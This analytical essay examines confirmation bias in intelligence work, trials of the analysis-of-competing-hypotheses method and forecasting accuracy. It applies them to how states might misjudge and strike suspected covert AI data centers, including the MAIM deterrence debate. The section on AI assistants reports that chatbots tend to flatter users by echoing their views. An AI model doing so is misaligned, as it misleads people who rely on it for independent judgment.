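An analyst who already suspects a company may count even a sensible precaution, such as moving its servers underground, as evidence of guilt. The inquiries into the Iraq estimates blamed confirmation bias for much of what went wrong. But an inquiry works backward from a known failure, and *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) notes in a footnote that anecdotes about the bias may themselves be examples of it. Experiments are a better test because researchers can give everyone the same evidence and see what each person does with it.

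### How a suspicion distorts evidence

Confirmation bias can affect which evidence people look for, how they read it and how much weight they give it. The classic experiment on how people look for evidence is from 1960, when the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to work it out by proposing other sets of three. People who guessed "numbers that go up by two" tended to propose sets that fit their guess, such as 1, 3, 5. They seldom tried a set that didn't, such as 1, 2, 10. That set also followed the rule, which was only that the numbers rise.

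An agency that suspects a data center of military work makes the same mistake if it asks its sources only which officers visit. They will probably name some, because armies buy computing from ordinary companies. The agency would learn more by also asking which hospitals and shops rent machines there.

Biased reading means taking neutral or contrary evidence as support, for example by treating encrypted traffic as a sign of secrecy when most commercial traffic is encrypted. Biased weighting is harder to notice. For example, an analyst may accept that a hospital's rental contract counts against the military explanation but treat it as a minor detail.

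### What analysts did with mixed evidence

In 1989 Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner asked pairs of Army intelligence analysts which of three routes an enemy would use to attack. As Cheikes and colleagues describe the experiment, each pair then received three rounds of 15 reports. In each round, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral. A pair that weighed the reports evenly would have finished about as confident as it began, but confidence tended to rise, whichever route the pair had chosen. The analysts usually recognized contrary reports as contrary but gave them less weight, and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception, much as American analysts did with inconvenient facts about Iraq.

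Cheikes and colleagues repeated the test with more and messier evidence, in a report that became a journal article by Lehner and colleagues in 2008. They gave 24 employees of a research corporation 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion that killed 47 sailors on the battleship USS *Iowa*. Half had worked as intelligence analysts, typically for nine or ten years. Nobody has established the cause, and the participants had to divide 100 points among three explanations: a crewman rammed the powder bags too hard, friction caused a spark, or a gun captain planted a device to kill himself and others.

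The evidence came in four batches. The first two favored the ramming and suicide explanations, and the last two contained more evidence against both. By the researchers' ratings, friction was then the best-supported explanation, but on average the participants still gave ramming the most points. This is only weak evidence that they clung to a first impression, because some of them disagreed with the researchers about how to weigh the evidence.

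The result on weighting was clearer. Participants rated how strongly each item of evidence supported or contradicted each explanation, and only 14 of their 984 ratings pointed the opposite way from the researchers' own. But the more confident participants were in an explanation, the more strongly they rated the next batch of evidence in its favor. The correlation (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one) was 0.47 for people who had never been analysts and 0.23 for those who had. Part of that link may reflect relevant knowledge rather than bias. An engineer who knows that static electricity can ignite powder has good reason both to favor that explanation and to take the evidence for it seriously.

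The order in which evidence arrives could greatly affect judgments about a suspected AI facility, because the file on a site usually begins with whatever made someone suspicious. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter in Martha Whitesmith's book on bias in intelligence analysis, pools earlier experiments on order effects. Whitesmith finds no compelling evidence that order effects or confirmation bias work differently in intelligence than elsewhere. Conditions that probably do matter include how much information people have, whether they must rely on memory and whether they will have to answer for their conclusions.

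### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known remedy is a technique that Richards Heuer developed for the CIA, the analysis of competing hypotheses. It makes analysts compare all the explanations at once instead of testing a favorite. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, set out its eight steps, which can be applied to an invented site, a new data center outside a provincial city:

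1. List every plausible explanation. Here they are a covert military AI project, a commercial cloud, a scientific computing center, and a decoy meant to draw attention away from the real project.
2. List the evidence, including evidence that one would expect to see but that is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and rate how well each item fits each explanation.
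4. Remove items that fit every explanation, since they cannot help to choose between them.
5. Add up the evidence *against* each explanation. The explanation with the least against it is the likeliest.
6. Ask which few items the conclusion depends on, and whether they could be mistaken or planted.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the less likely ones.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

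In the matrix below, +2 means that the evidence fits an explanation very well and −2 that it fits very badly.

| Evidence | Military AI | Commercial cloud | Scientific computing | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling units and a substation (removed at step 4) | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| A shell company owns the site | +2 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Little data enters or leaves | +2 | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| Army officers have visited | +2 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
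| Local university papers thank a new supercomputer | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total of the negative ratings | −1 | −4 | −2 | −1 |

The military and decoy explanations tie for first place, as they nearly always will, because a competent decoy copies the signs of the real thing. In the matrix, only the university papers count against the military explanation, so the next step is to find out whether the university's machine is in this building.

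The method has no step for base rates, and including them changes the ranking in this example. Suppose that of 1,000 comparable sites, 739 are commercial clouds, 250 are scientific centers, 10 are covert military projects and 1 is a decoy. Suppose also that the items of evidence are independent, and that ratings of +2, +1, −1 and −2 mean an 80, 50, 10 and 5 percent chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Scientific computing is then the most likely explanation at about 46 percent, followed by military AI at 37, a commercial cloud at 13 and a decoy at 4. The matrix had ranked scientific computing third.

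Heuer's rule of counting only contrary evidence can also cause problems. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives the example of an explanation with four items strongly supporting it and one strongly contradicting it. Under the rule, it ranks below an explanation that has almost no support but only one mild contradiction.

### Testing the method on analysts

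The most informative trial involved 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Trainers taught 25 of them the analysis of competing hypotheses in a half-day session and taught the rest only after the experiment was over. Two papers cover this experiment. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, studied the analysts' written reasoning, and Mandel and colleagues studied the probabilities they gave afterward.

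The analysts all had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the right answer. The man had a 46 percent chance of belonging to the Conda tribe, which made up 30 percent of the population, and a 31 percent chance of belonging to the larger Dengo tribe.

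| | Trained in the method | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of how diagnostic each clue was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |

Guessing would have produced about 6 right answers in 25, so neither group did well. The difference in average error could easily be chance. The trained analysts were much better at recognizing which clues were useful, but this did not make their answers more accurate. Only five of them counted contrary evidence alone, as the method requires. Most of the untrained analysts whose method was clear weighed the evidence for and against each tribe without being told to, which suggests that not all of them had the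 bias Heuer wanted to cure.

Other trials mostly had similar results. On the *Iowa* problem, the method greatly reduced biased weighting among people with no experience as analysts but not among those with experience, although each group had only five to seven members. In an experiment with an intelligence scenario, Whitesmith found that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effects of order. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020) reports that law students preferred questions that might clear a suspect whether or not they used the method, so there was no bias to remove. The students also failed to apply the method properly.

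Otzipka and Volbert ran the newest trial, with 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how German courts assess witnesses. Each read a child abuse case in the role of an expert hired by the defense, the victim's side or the court. Participants in the defense role put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the testimony than those in the victim's-side role did. The method meant to reduce bias made no significant difference, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. An analyst whose government has already publicly accused a rival is in a similar position to a hired expert.

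### The case for keeping it

An early study by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, was more favorable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported that Folker found significant advantages over less formal approaches. Cheikes and colleagues call the result mixed because the method helped analysts solve one problem but made no difference on another. According to Mandel and colleagues, a 2017 review by Coulthart judged the evidence for the method "highly credible", but they reject that verdict because the studies behind it were small and inconsistent.

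In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer also recommends the method for controversial questions because it leaves an "audit trail" of what analysts considered. This argument seems sound, and the trials barely test it. In the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes, a shared matrix might have shown the agencies which items of evidence they rated differently.

Most of the trained analysts in the British trial departed from the method, so a defender could also say that the trial tested a half-day course rather than the method itself. Dhami and colleagues answer that intelligence organizations depart from it too. The British defense ministry's handbook tells analysts to add up scores in a way that Heuer's rules do not allow. A technique that professionals can't follow even after training will not protect anyone from error.

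One objection to the trials is that the tribe problem was too tidy, since the analysts received every explanation and every probability in advance. An American government handbook claims that the method is highly effective when there is a lot of evidence to absorb, though Mandel and colleagues note that it cites no evidence for this. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. But a checklist could help when the facts are scattered across 500 reports, even if it is useless when they all fit on one page. The *Iowa* experiment came closest to testing this, and in it the method helped only the novices.

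None of these experiments closely resembles a judgment about a suspected AI facility. The British analysts were told to assume that the captured man had taken a truth serum, so they did not have to allow for lies. They worked alone for a morning or an afternoon and faced no consequences if they were wrong. An agency judging a foreign data center may face an opponent who plants evidence, and it may never learn the right answer. High stakes might make analysts more careful, but they also bring superiors who want a particular conclusion.

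### Arithmetic, training and keeping score

Mandel and colleagues had more success with simple arithmetic. Analysts often give competing explanations probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. The trained analysts' four figures added up to 177 percent on average, and the untrained analysts' to 154. If someone answers 20, 30, 40 and 30, subtracting 5 from each makes them add up to 100. Correcting everyone's figures in this way cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Most of the gain from averaging came from combining the figures of two or three people.

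The 61 percent improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. Averaging pulls every estimate toward the middle. An analyst who ignored all 12 clues and repeated each tribe's share of the population would have had an average error of about 9.5 points, almost as low as the error of 50 analysts' combined estimates. Averaging the analysts' estimates did put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random numbers could not do.

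Stronger evidence comes from a series of forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence agencies' research arm funded between 2011 and 2015. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how five university groups competed to predict events such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. The organizers judged them by the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and what happened. A forecast of 80 percent receives a penalty of 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not, so confident forecasts that prove wrong are penalized heavily.

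The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, used volunteers. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analyzes more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of them made about 199 events over two years. Accurate forecasters tended to be intelligent, politically informed and open-minded. Forecasters also tended to be more accurate if they were trained in probability or worked in teams that discussed their reasons. The training encouraged people to start with how often similar events happen, the step that Heuer's method leaves out. The project also moved its best 2 percent of forecasters into elite teams, where they became even more accurate.

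Precise numbers also helped. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts to match the vague expressions that analysts commonly use, and this consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Rules that tie each expression to a range of percentages prevent misunderstandings, but they also discard information that a good analyst may have.

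Questions in forecasting tournaments are settled by a deadline, but nobody may ever find out whether a foreign building was a military laboratory. An agency could ask its analysts smaller questions that can be checked, such as whether a suspected site's second substation will be working by March or whether its owner will announce a customer this year. Analysts who kept getting these wrong would deserve less trust when they judge whether the site is a military laboratory.

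### How accurate are real intelligence forecasts?

One intelligence unit in Canada gave numerical probabilities in its forecasts, which allowed outsiders to check them. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) extracted 1,514 forecasts from the unit's reports between 2005 and 2011 and had subject experts establish what happened. In one forecast, analysts gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

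The forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. The main fault was too little confidence. Events that the analysts called 75 percent likely happened more often than that, and they were most cautious on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes corrected this with the formula

new probability = *p*^*a* ÷ (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*),

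where *p* is the original forecast and *a* is a number that they adjusted to fit the record. With *a* at 2.2, a forecast of 75 percent becomes about 92. The typical gap between the forecasts and the actual frequencies fell from 12.7 points to 4.2.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubted that the unit was as good as it looked. Nearly all the forecasts covered less than a year, and more than half earned an almost perfect score, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Experts rated the questions' difficulty only afterward, when they could have known the outcomes. Mandel and Barnes had also excluded about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous, though they found that including them would have changed the result little. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts.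 It found the same accuracy and excessive caution in those it could score, and no support for the idea that easy questions explained the result.

The Canadian record is encouraging about intelligence analysts in general, but an agency should not apply its correction formula to judgments about hidden sites. The formula pushes every forecast toward certainty, which helps a unit that is too cautious but would have made the overconfident Iraq estimates worse. An agency needs a record of its own past judgments on similar sites before it can know which way to correct. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations do not track their accuracy at all.

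Without such a record, agencies learn mainly from scandals. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe "accountability ping-pong", in which politicians blame an agency for a missed threat and later for a false alarm. Their 2014 article summarizes the lesson agencies draw as "don't make the last mistake". This lesson may make an agency quicker or slower to raise an alarm without making it better at telling real threats from false ones. Something similar happened between the surprise of 1991 and the Iraq estimate of 2002.

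### The standards written after Iraq

In 2004 Congress required common standards for analysis, which led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, which also defines "likely". According to *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), the directive requires analysts, among other things, to describe the credibility of their sources, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and say when a judgment has changed. An office under the Director of National Intelligence grades reports against these standards.

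To test whether graders would agree, Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people with graduate training in the humanities mark 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, after two hours of practice together. On a scale where agreement below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent, agreement was 0.37 for a single grader's marks, 0.61 for the average of three graders and 0.90 for the average of all 15. One reviewer's approval of a report on a suspected site is therefore weak reassurance. The experiment did not test whether reports with high marks are more often right, which matters more to a government deciding whether to attack.

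The evidence for the directive's remedies, and for the other safeguards agencies adopted, is uneven. Checking sources has the most obvious justification, because travel records eventually exposed Curveball and someone could have looked at them years earlier. Stating doubt openly has a more mixed record. Officials passed over dissents in the Iraq estimate, but separate confidence levels for al-Kibar helped persuade President Bush not to bomb it.

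Groups also seem to be less biased when their members disagree at the start. In *The CACHE study*, Convertino, Billman and colleagues (2008) had students analyze evidence in groups of three and found much less bias when the members started with different views. There were only nine groups, and some bias remained in all of them, as Dhami and colleagues point out.

In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that groups thought harder when someone sincerely disagreed than when a devil's advocate was assigned to argue the other side. Israel's military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after failing to foresee the 1973 war, but Hamas still surprised it in October 2023. One failure can't show how many errors such a unit prevents, but it shows that commanders can have official skeptics and still ignore warning signs.

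A red team works separately from the main analysts, so it can produce a more independent estimate. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, American officials' estimates of the chance that he was there ranged from about 40 to 95 percent, with a red team's at the low end. He was there, so the lower estimates were less accurate. The exercise was still useful because it showed President Barack Obama how much the experts disagreed, which a single agreed figure would have hidden.

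### AI models as analysts' assistants

*AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier* (Skiadas, 2025) argues that AI is changing every stage of intelligence work and plays a crucial role in targeting decisions. AI's effect on confirmation bias probably depends on what analysts ask it to do. A model that can search a whole archive should help most with looking for evidence. For example, a search for any object with the dimensions of Iraq's aluminum tubes might have led the Army's experts to the matching rocket in minutes.

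Asking a model for an opinion is riskier, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic found that five leading chatbots often gave answers that matched the views users had expressed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. Companies have since replaced those models, but they still train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the answers, which encourages flattery. An analyst who asks the loaded question "What suggests that this site is military?" will get a fluent list of reasons and may mistake it for independent support.

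An agency could test this fairly cheaply by giving two groups of analysts the same file on a site whose purpose is known, telling one group that headquarters suspects a weapons project, and letting half of each group use a model. The two groups' estimates would be closer together among analysts who used the model than among those who did not if it corrected bias, and further apart if it reinforced it. The test should include some planted evidence, since the tribe experiment left out deception.

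AI could also weaken the benefit of combining estimates. Averaging works because people make different mistakes, but three analysts who consult the same model may all make the same one. Analysts could preserve some independence by writing down their own probabilities before consulting the model.

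## Why a state might strike on weak evidence, and how errors escalate

Even a perfectly calibrated analyst can give a leader only a probability. Whether a 10 percent chance justifies an attack depends on what the leader expects to lose by waiting and by striking in error. Bush and Olmert had much the same intelligence on al-Kibar but made opposite choices, largely because they weighed those losses differently.

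### How likely is likely enough

A simple model captures the choice. Let *p* be the probability that the site is the feared project, *M* the loss that a strike would avert if it is, *K* the cost of striking in any case, and *F* the added cost of striking an innocent site. A government that holds back has an expected loss of *pM*. A government that strikes pays *K* for certain and also *F* if it is wrong, which comes to *K* + (1 − *p*)*F* on average. Striking pays when *pM* is the larger amount, which rearranges to

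*p* > (*K* + *F*) ÷ (*M* + *F*).

The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| What the government believes | *K* | *F* | *M* | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project would give the rival a useful weapon | 5 | 20 | 100 | 21 percent |
| The project would give the rival lasting dominance | 5 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.5 percent |
| Lasting dominance, but the rival can hit back hard | 300 | 20 | 1,000 | 31 percent |
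| A useful weapon, and sabotage would be cheap and hard to trace | 1 | 2 | 100 | 3 percent |

A government can move from the first row to the second without learning anything new about the site, simply by becoming convinced that AI will give someone a decisive lead. In the earlier invented example of 200 data centers, a site with one suspicious sign had an 8 percent chance of being a covert project. A government that feared the project would produce a useful weapon would leave the site alone, while one that feared it would lead to lasting dominance would attack.

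The last row suggests that mistakes should be most common in covert sabotage, where the public is least likely to hear of them. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, makes a related point in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Some ways of attacking AI projects require little of the attacker, so a low chance of success is a weak deterrent.

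*M* is also much harder to estimate than the other quantities. It depends on whether the project would succeed, whether success would bring dominance, how the rival would use that dominance, and how much of the harm a strike would prevent. If a strike would only delay the rival, and so prevent a tenth of a loss of 1,000, *M* falls to 100 and the required probability rises from 2.5 percent back to 21 percent.

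In another chapter of the same volume, James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that if AI might do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI work everywhere at once, by force if necessary. In the formula, this assumption makes *M* unlimited, which pushes the required probability to zero. Fearon takes this as a reason to ask what even a very capable AI could not do, rather than as a reason to attack.

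The United States came close to such a policy after September 11, 2001. According to a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind, the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met al-Qaeda's leaders. Cheney replied that if there was a 1 percent chance that they were helping al-Qaeda get a bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". This became known as the one percent doctrine.

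The doctrine is right that a 1 percent chance can justify a strike, but wrong to treat that chance as a certainty. With *K* at 5 and *F* at 20, a 1 percent chance justifies a strike if the loss would be about 2,500, and a nuclear explosion in New York might well be that bad. But a government facing a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 should accept a loss of only about 10 to remove the risk, whereas it should accept almost 1,000 if the loss were certain. The doctrine therefore removes the main reason to hold back from a response that would itself cause large losses. A government that applied it to 100 separate suspicions, each with a 1 percent chance of being true, would act on all of them, though on average only one would be true.

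The formula also leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. Waiting usually has some value unless the government believes it has no time, and a government that expects sudden AI breakthroughs is more likely to believe that.

### Why the two sides might not make a deal

A strike wastes resources on both sides, so there should be some bargain that both would prefer. Fearon's 1995 paper became the standard account of why states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is a commitment problem, in which a state would gain from making a promise but nobody can rely on it to keep the promise later. Fearon's main example is preventive war.

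Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two states dispute something worth 100, of which 10 is this year's share and 90 is the value of all later years. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning and loses 10 in the fighting, so war is worth 40 to each. Splitting everything equally would give each 50. But one state is rising fast and will have an 80 percent chance of winning next year. A war then would be worth only 8 to the declining state (20 percent of 90, minus the 10 lost in fighting), so the rising state would have no reason to leave it much more than that. Even if the rising state gave up all of this year's share, the declining state would end up with about 18. It does better by attacking now and getting 40, although both states would have preferred the equal split.

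A declining state may strike even if it expects no attack, because it fears the settlement it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Hendrycks and Khoja apply this reasoning to superintelligence, arguing that Russia would not be comforted by American assurances that the technology was for peaceful purposes.

In this example, both states know exactly how fast the balance is shifting, so neither attacks by mistake. In a 2014 article, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added the possibility of hidden arming. They found that if a state's decision to arm is visible, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If the decision is hidden, the state may be tempted to arm and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. They also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state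 that is not arming.

The strike threshold, the probability that a site is real at which a government is undecided about attacking, helps explain why a state might strike on weak evidence. If the government always bombed ambiguous sites, its rival would never dare to build a real project, and the bombing would be pointless. If it never bombed, the rival would build. In a simplified version of the model, the government therefore bombs some ambiguous sites, and the rival cheats just often enough to keep the government at its threshold. The share of real projects among the bombed sites then equals the threshold. About four in five strikes hit sites without a real project if the threshold is 21 percent, and 39 in 40 do if it is 2.5 percent.

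Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The theory explains well why the United States was willing to fight a much weaker country on inconclusive evidence. It fits the intelligence less well, because American agencies wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, rather than describing a small risk worth eliminating. An ordinary error of judgment had raised their estimate far above any plausible threshold for attacking.

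In 2016, Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe modeled how such suspicions change over time. In their model, one state may be working on a nuclear weapon, and another gets only imperfect signs of its progress. The second state can tolerate a program that seems far from success, but the danger of war grows when it estimates that the program is close to completion, so a mistake about the stage of the work can be as dangerous as a mistake about its purpose. Foreign estimates of a country's AI progress can change suddenly, as they did when DeepSeek released R1.

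*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) applies game theory to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. If the rivals play the game only once, each does best by sabotaging the other. Cooperation can become worthwhile when the model includes dangers that build up for everyone, such as AI that escapes control.

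### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the decisive shift to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then become impossible to close. A rival would have reason to stop the project whether or not the leading state kept control of the result.

A rival would also have the means to sabotage an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most AI laboratories have lax security and that powerful states could block the chip supply chain for months or years. They regard the pursuit of total dominance as aggression, and sabotage as self-defense against it. They argue that if sabotage is likely anyway, governments should at least agree on rules for it.

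Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several protections against mistakes. They want governments to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody sabotages a data center that only runs consumer services. They also suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections and so rely less on spying.

Gradual escalation is the best part of the idea, because the evidence a government needs depends on the kind of attack it is considering. Weak evidence can sometimes justify a limited intrusion but not a missile strike. The government can then see how the rival reacts before deciding whether to go further. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if the rival hardened its facilities and refused to talk, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

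A government can't safely infer guilt from a hardened site, because the attacks of 2026 gave ordinary companies reason to harden theirs too. Some of MAIM's critics recommend hardening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose deterring conflict over AI by making the industry resilient enough to survive an attack. An innocent company that took this advice after a mistaken cyberattack would look guilty to the government that had attacked it, and might suffer a worse attack.

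### What the critics say

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all then writing for RAND, published an early critique in March 2025, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The critique is that neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress is also unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious moment to attack. Each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", which could result in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The RAND group also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that halted its project would lose as much as a state whose project was sabotaged.

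In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy list seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable. They find that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Defenders of MAIM have replied to most of these points.

| Nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Reply from MAIM's defenders |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line | AI advances in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack | Fully automated AI research is a red line, and vague lines can also deter |
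| States can see missiles coming | Developers might hide or disperse their work, and outsiders may misjudge what a visible model can do | Rivals can agree on transparency and verification |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's code and methods | The threat of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace the saboteur |
| Retaliation is almost sure to succeed | Owners can rebuild data centers or move the work | Having to harden facilities would itself slow a project down |
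| Both sides understand the rules | Few governments think this way yet | Norms change, and nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

The reply about red lines is partly persuasive. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying what would count as one, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a vague line works best when the other side can stay well away from it, and a company that trains large models for ordinary commercial reasons can't, because the same activity may look like a step toward dominance.

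Speed makes the problem worse. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the proposal falls short of standard conditions for successful deterrence. Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take longer and add that governments could set an earlier red line to allow more time. But many more ordinary projects would cross an earlier line, causing more false positives.

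Defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are right that fear of sabotage could discourage a project even if the saboteur stayed anonymous, but this argument only addresses deterrence. After an attack, the victim will still try to work out who did it, and may retaliate against whoever seems most likely to be responsible.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance of the outcome that MAIM predicts. He reaches this figure by multiplying three probabilities, taking the United States as the leader. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American work by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the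 United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

The same figures imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the most dangerous outcome. These are one researcher's guesses, and the claims are not independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Delaney acknowledges this. The exercise is still useful because it shows that someone who finds each step fairly likely should doubt that all of them will happen.

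### Would dominance be worth a war?

The incentive to strike on weak evidence depends largely on whether an AI lead would be decisive. In his 2025 chapter, Fearon argues that it would not be, at least against a state with nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population, but its nuclear forces make it fairly safe from invasion by anyone. To change that, an AI-enabled attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at once, in an operation it could never rehearse at full scale. The defender could also smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon concludes that a sudden AI advantage is not likely enough to warrant preemptive attacks.

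If he is right, leaders who fear domination are using far too large an *M* and need stronger evidence than they think. His argument applies only to states with nuclear weapons, though. A state without them has more to fear from a rival's AI and is also much safer to attack. Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons when Israel bombed their reactors, and the United States invaded Iraq but not North Korea. A mistaken strike on a suspected AI facility is therefore more likely to hit a small or middle-sized country than the United States or China.

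Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more worried. They argue that a race could lead to war as well as to defeat by a rival or loss of control over AI. They concede that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. They suggest that the early stages of such self-improvement may already be under way, since AI coding agents now play a crucial part in building AI.

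Officials who think superintelligence is fiction have a very high threshold for attacking. If AI progress changes their minds, that threshold could fall quickly, before their spies get better at telling data centers apart. Mueller observes that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress, so he advises the leading country not to oversell AI's military potential to a rival that already feels insecure. American companies, however, have an incentive to oversell AI because bold claims attract investors.

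### Making restraint believable

If fear makes a state willing to strike on weaker evidence, reassurance should raise the standard of evidence it requires. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other governments that it would not use a decisive AI lead to threaten their survival. The paper's answer depends heavily on how sure those governments are that the United States will gain such a lead.

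A rival may doubt that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy the rival's government. If the rival gives each of these a 50 percent probability, a feared loss of 1,000 becomes an expected loss of 125. With *K* at 5 and *F* at 20, the confidence needed to justify a strike then rises from 2.5 percent to 17 percent. If American promises cut the last probability to 25 percent, the threshold would rise to about 30 percent, so the promises could make a difference without being fully convincing.

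Such promises would still be hard to believe. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift problem": a penalty large enough to enforce a promise today may look trivial to a country that has since become dominant. An aggressive government could also pretend to be restrained until it had the lead. In their "type shift problem", a sincere government may be replaced or change its mind once it has overwhelming power. They suggest, among other things, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behavior. Delaney raises a similar idea, that models refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block any attempt to build a successor without that safeguard, but doubts that the United States would bind itself so tightly.

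Patell and Guest also explain why promises from Washington matter when private companies build the models. They cite research finding that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. Officials who think this way could easily mistake a company's commercial project for a government one.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, while investing in intelligence and resilience. He thinks this would be enough because superintelligence will probably arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment will seem to be the last chance to act. If he is wrong about that, his plan offers less protection, though resilience would still reduce what an attacker could hope to gain.

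### How a mistake could spread

Mueller notes that wars rarely begin by accident. Large wars between great powers are the easiest to deter because the harm they would do is so obvious. A wrongful strike need not lead to a wider war, as the Belgrade embassy bombing showed. The more likely danger is that a small or secret attack that seemed safe at the time will escalate.

A state might strike on weak evidence because each side fears that the other will strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling compared this to a homeowner meeting a burglar at night when both have guns. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to. Suppose a state rates the harm from suffering the first blow at 100 and the harm from striking first at 20. It should strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 20 percent. If its cyber specialists find foreign code in a data center's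 control system, they may think the chance has passed that point even though the intruders were only spying. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis.

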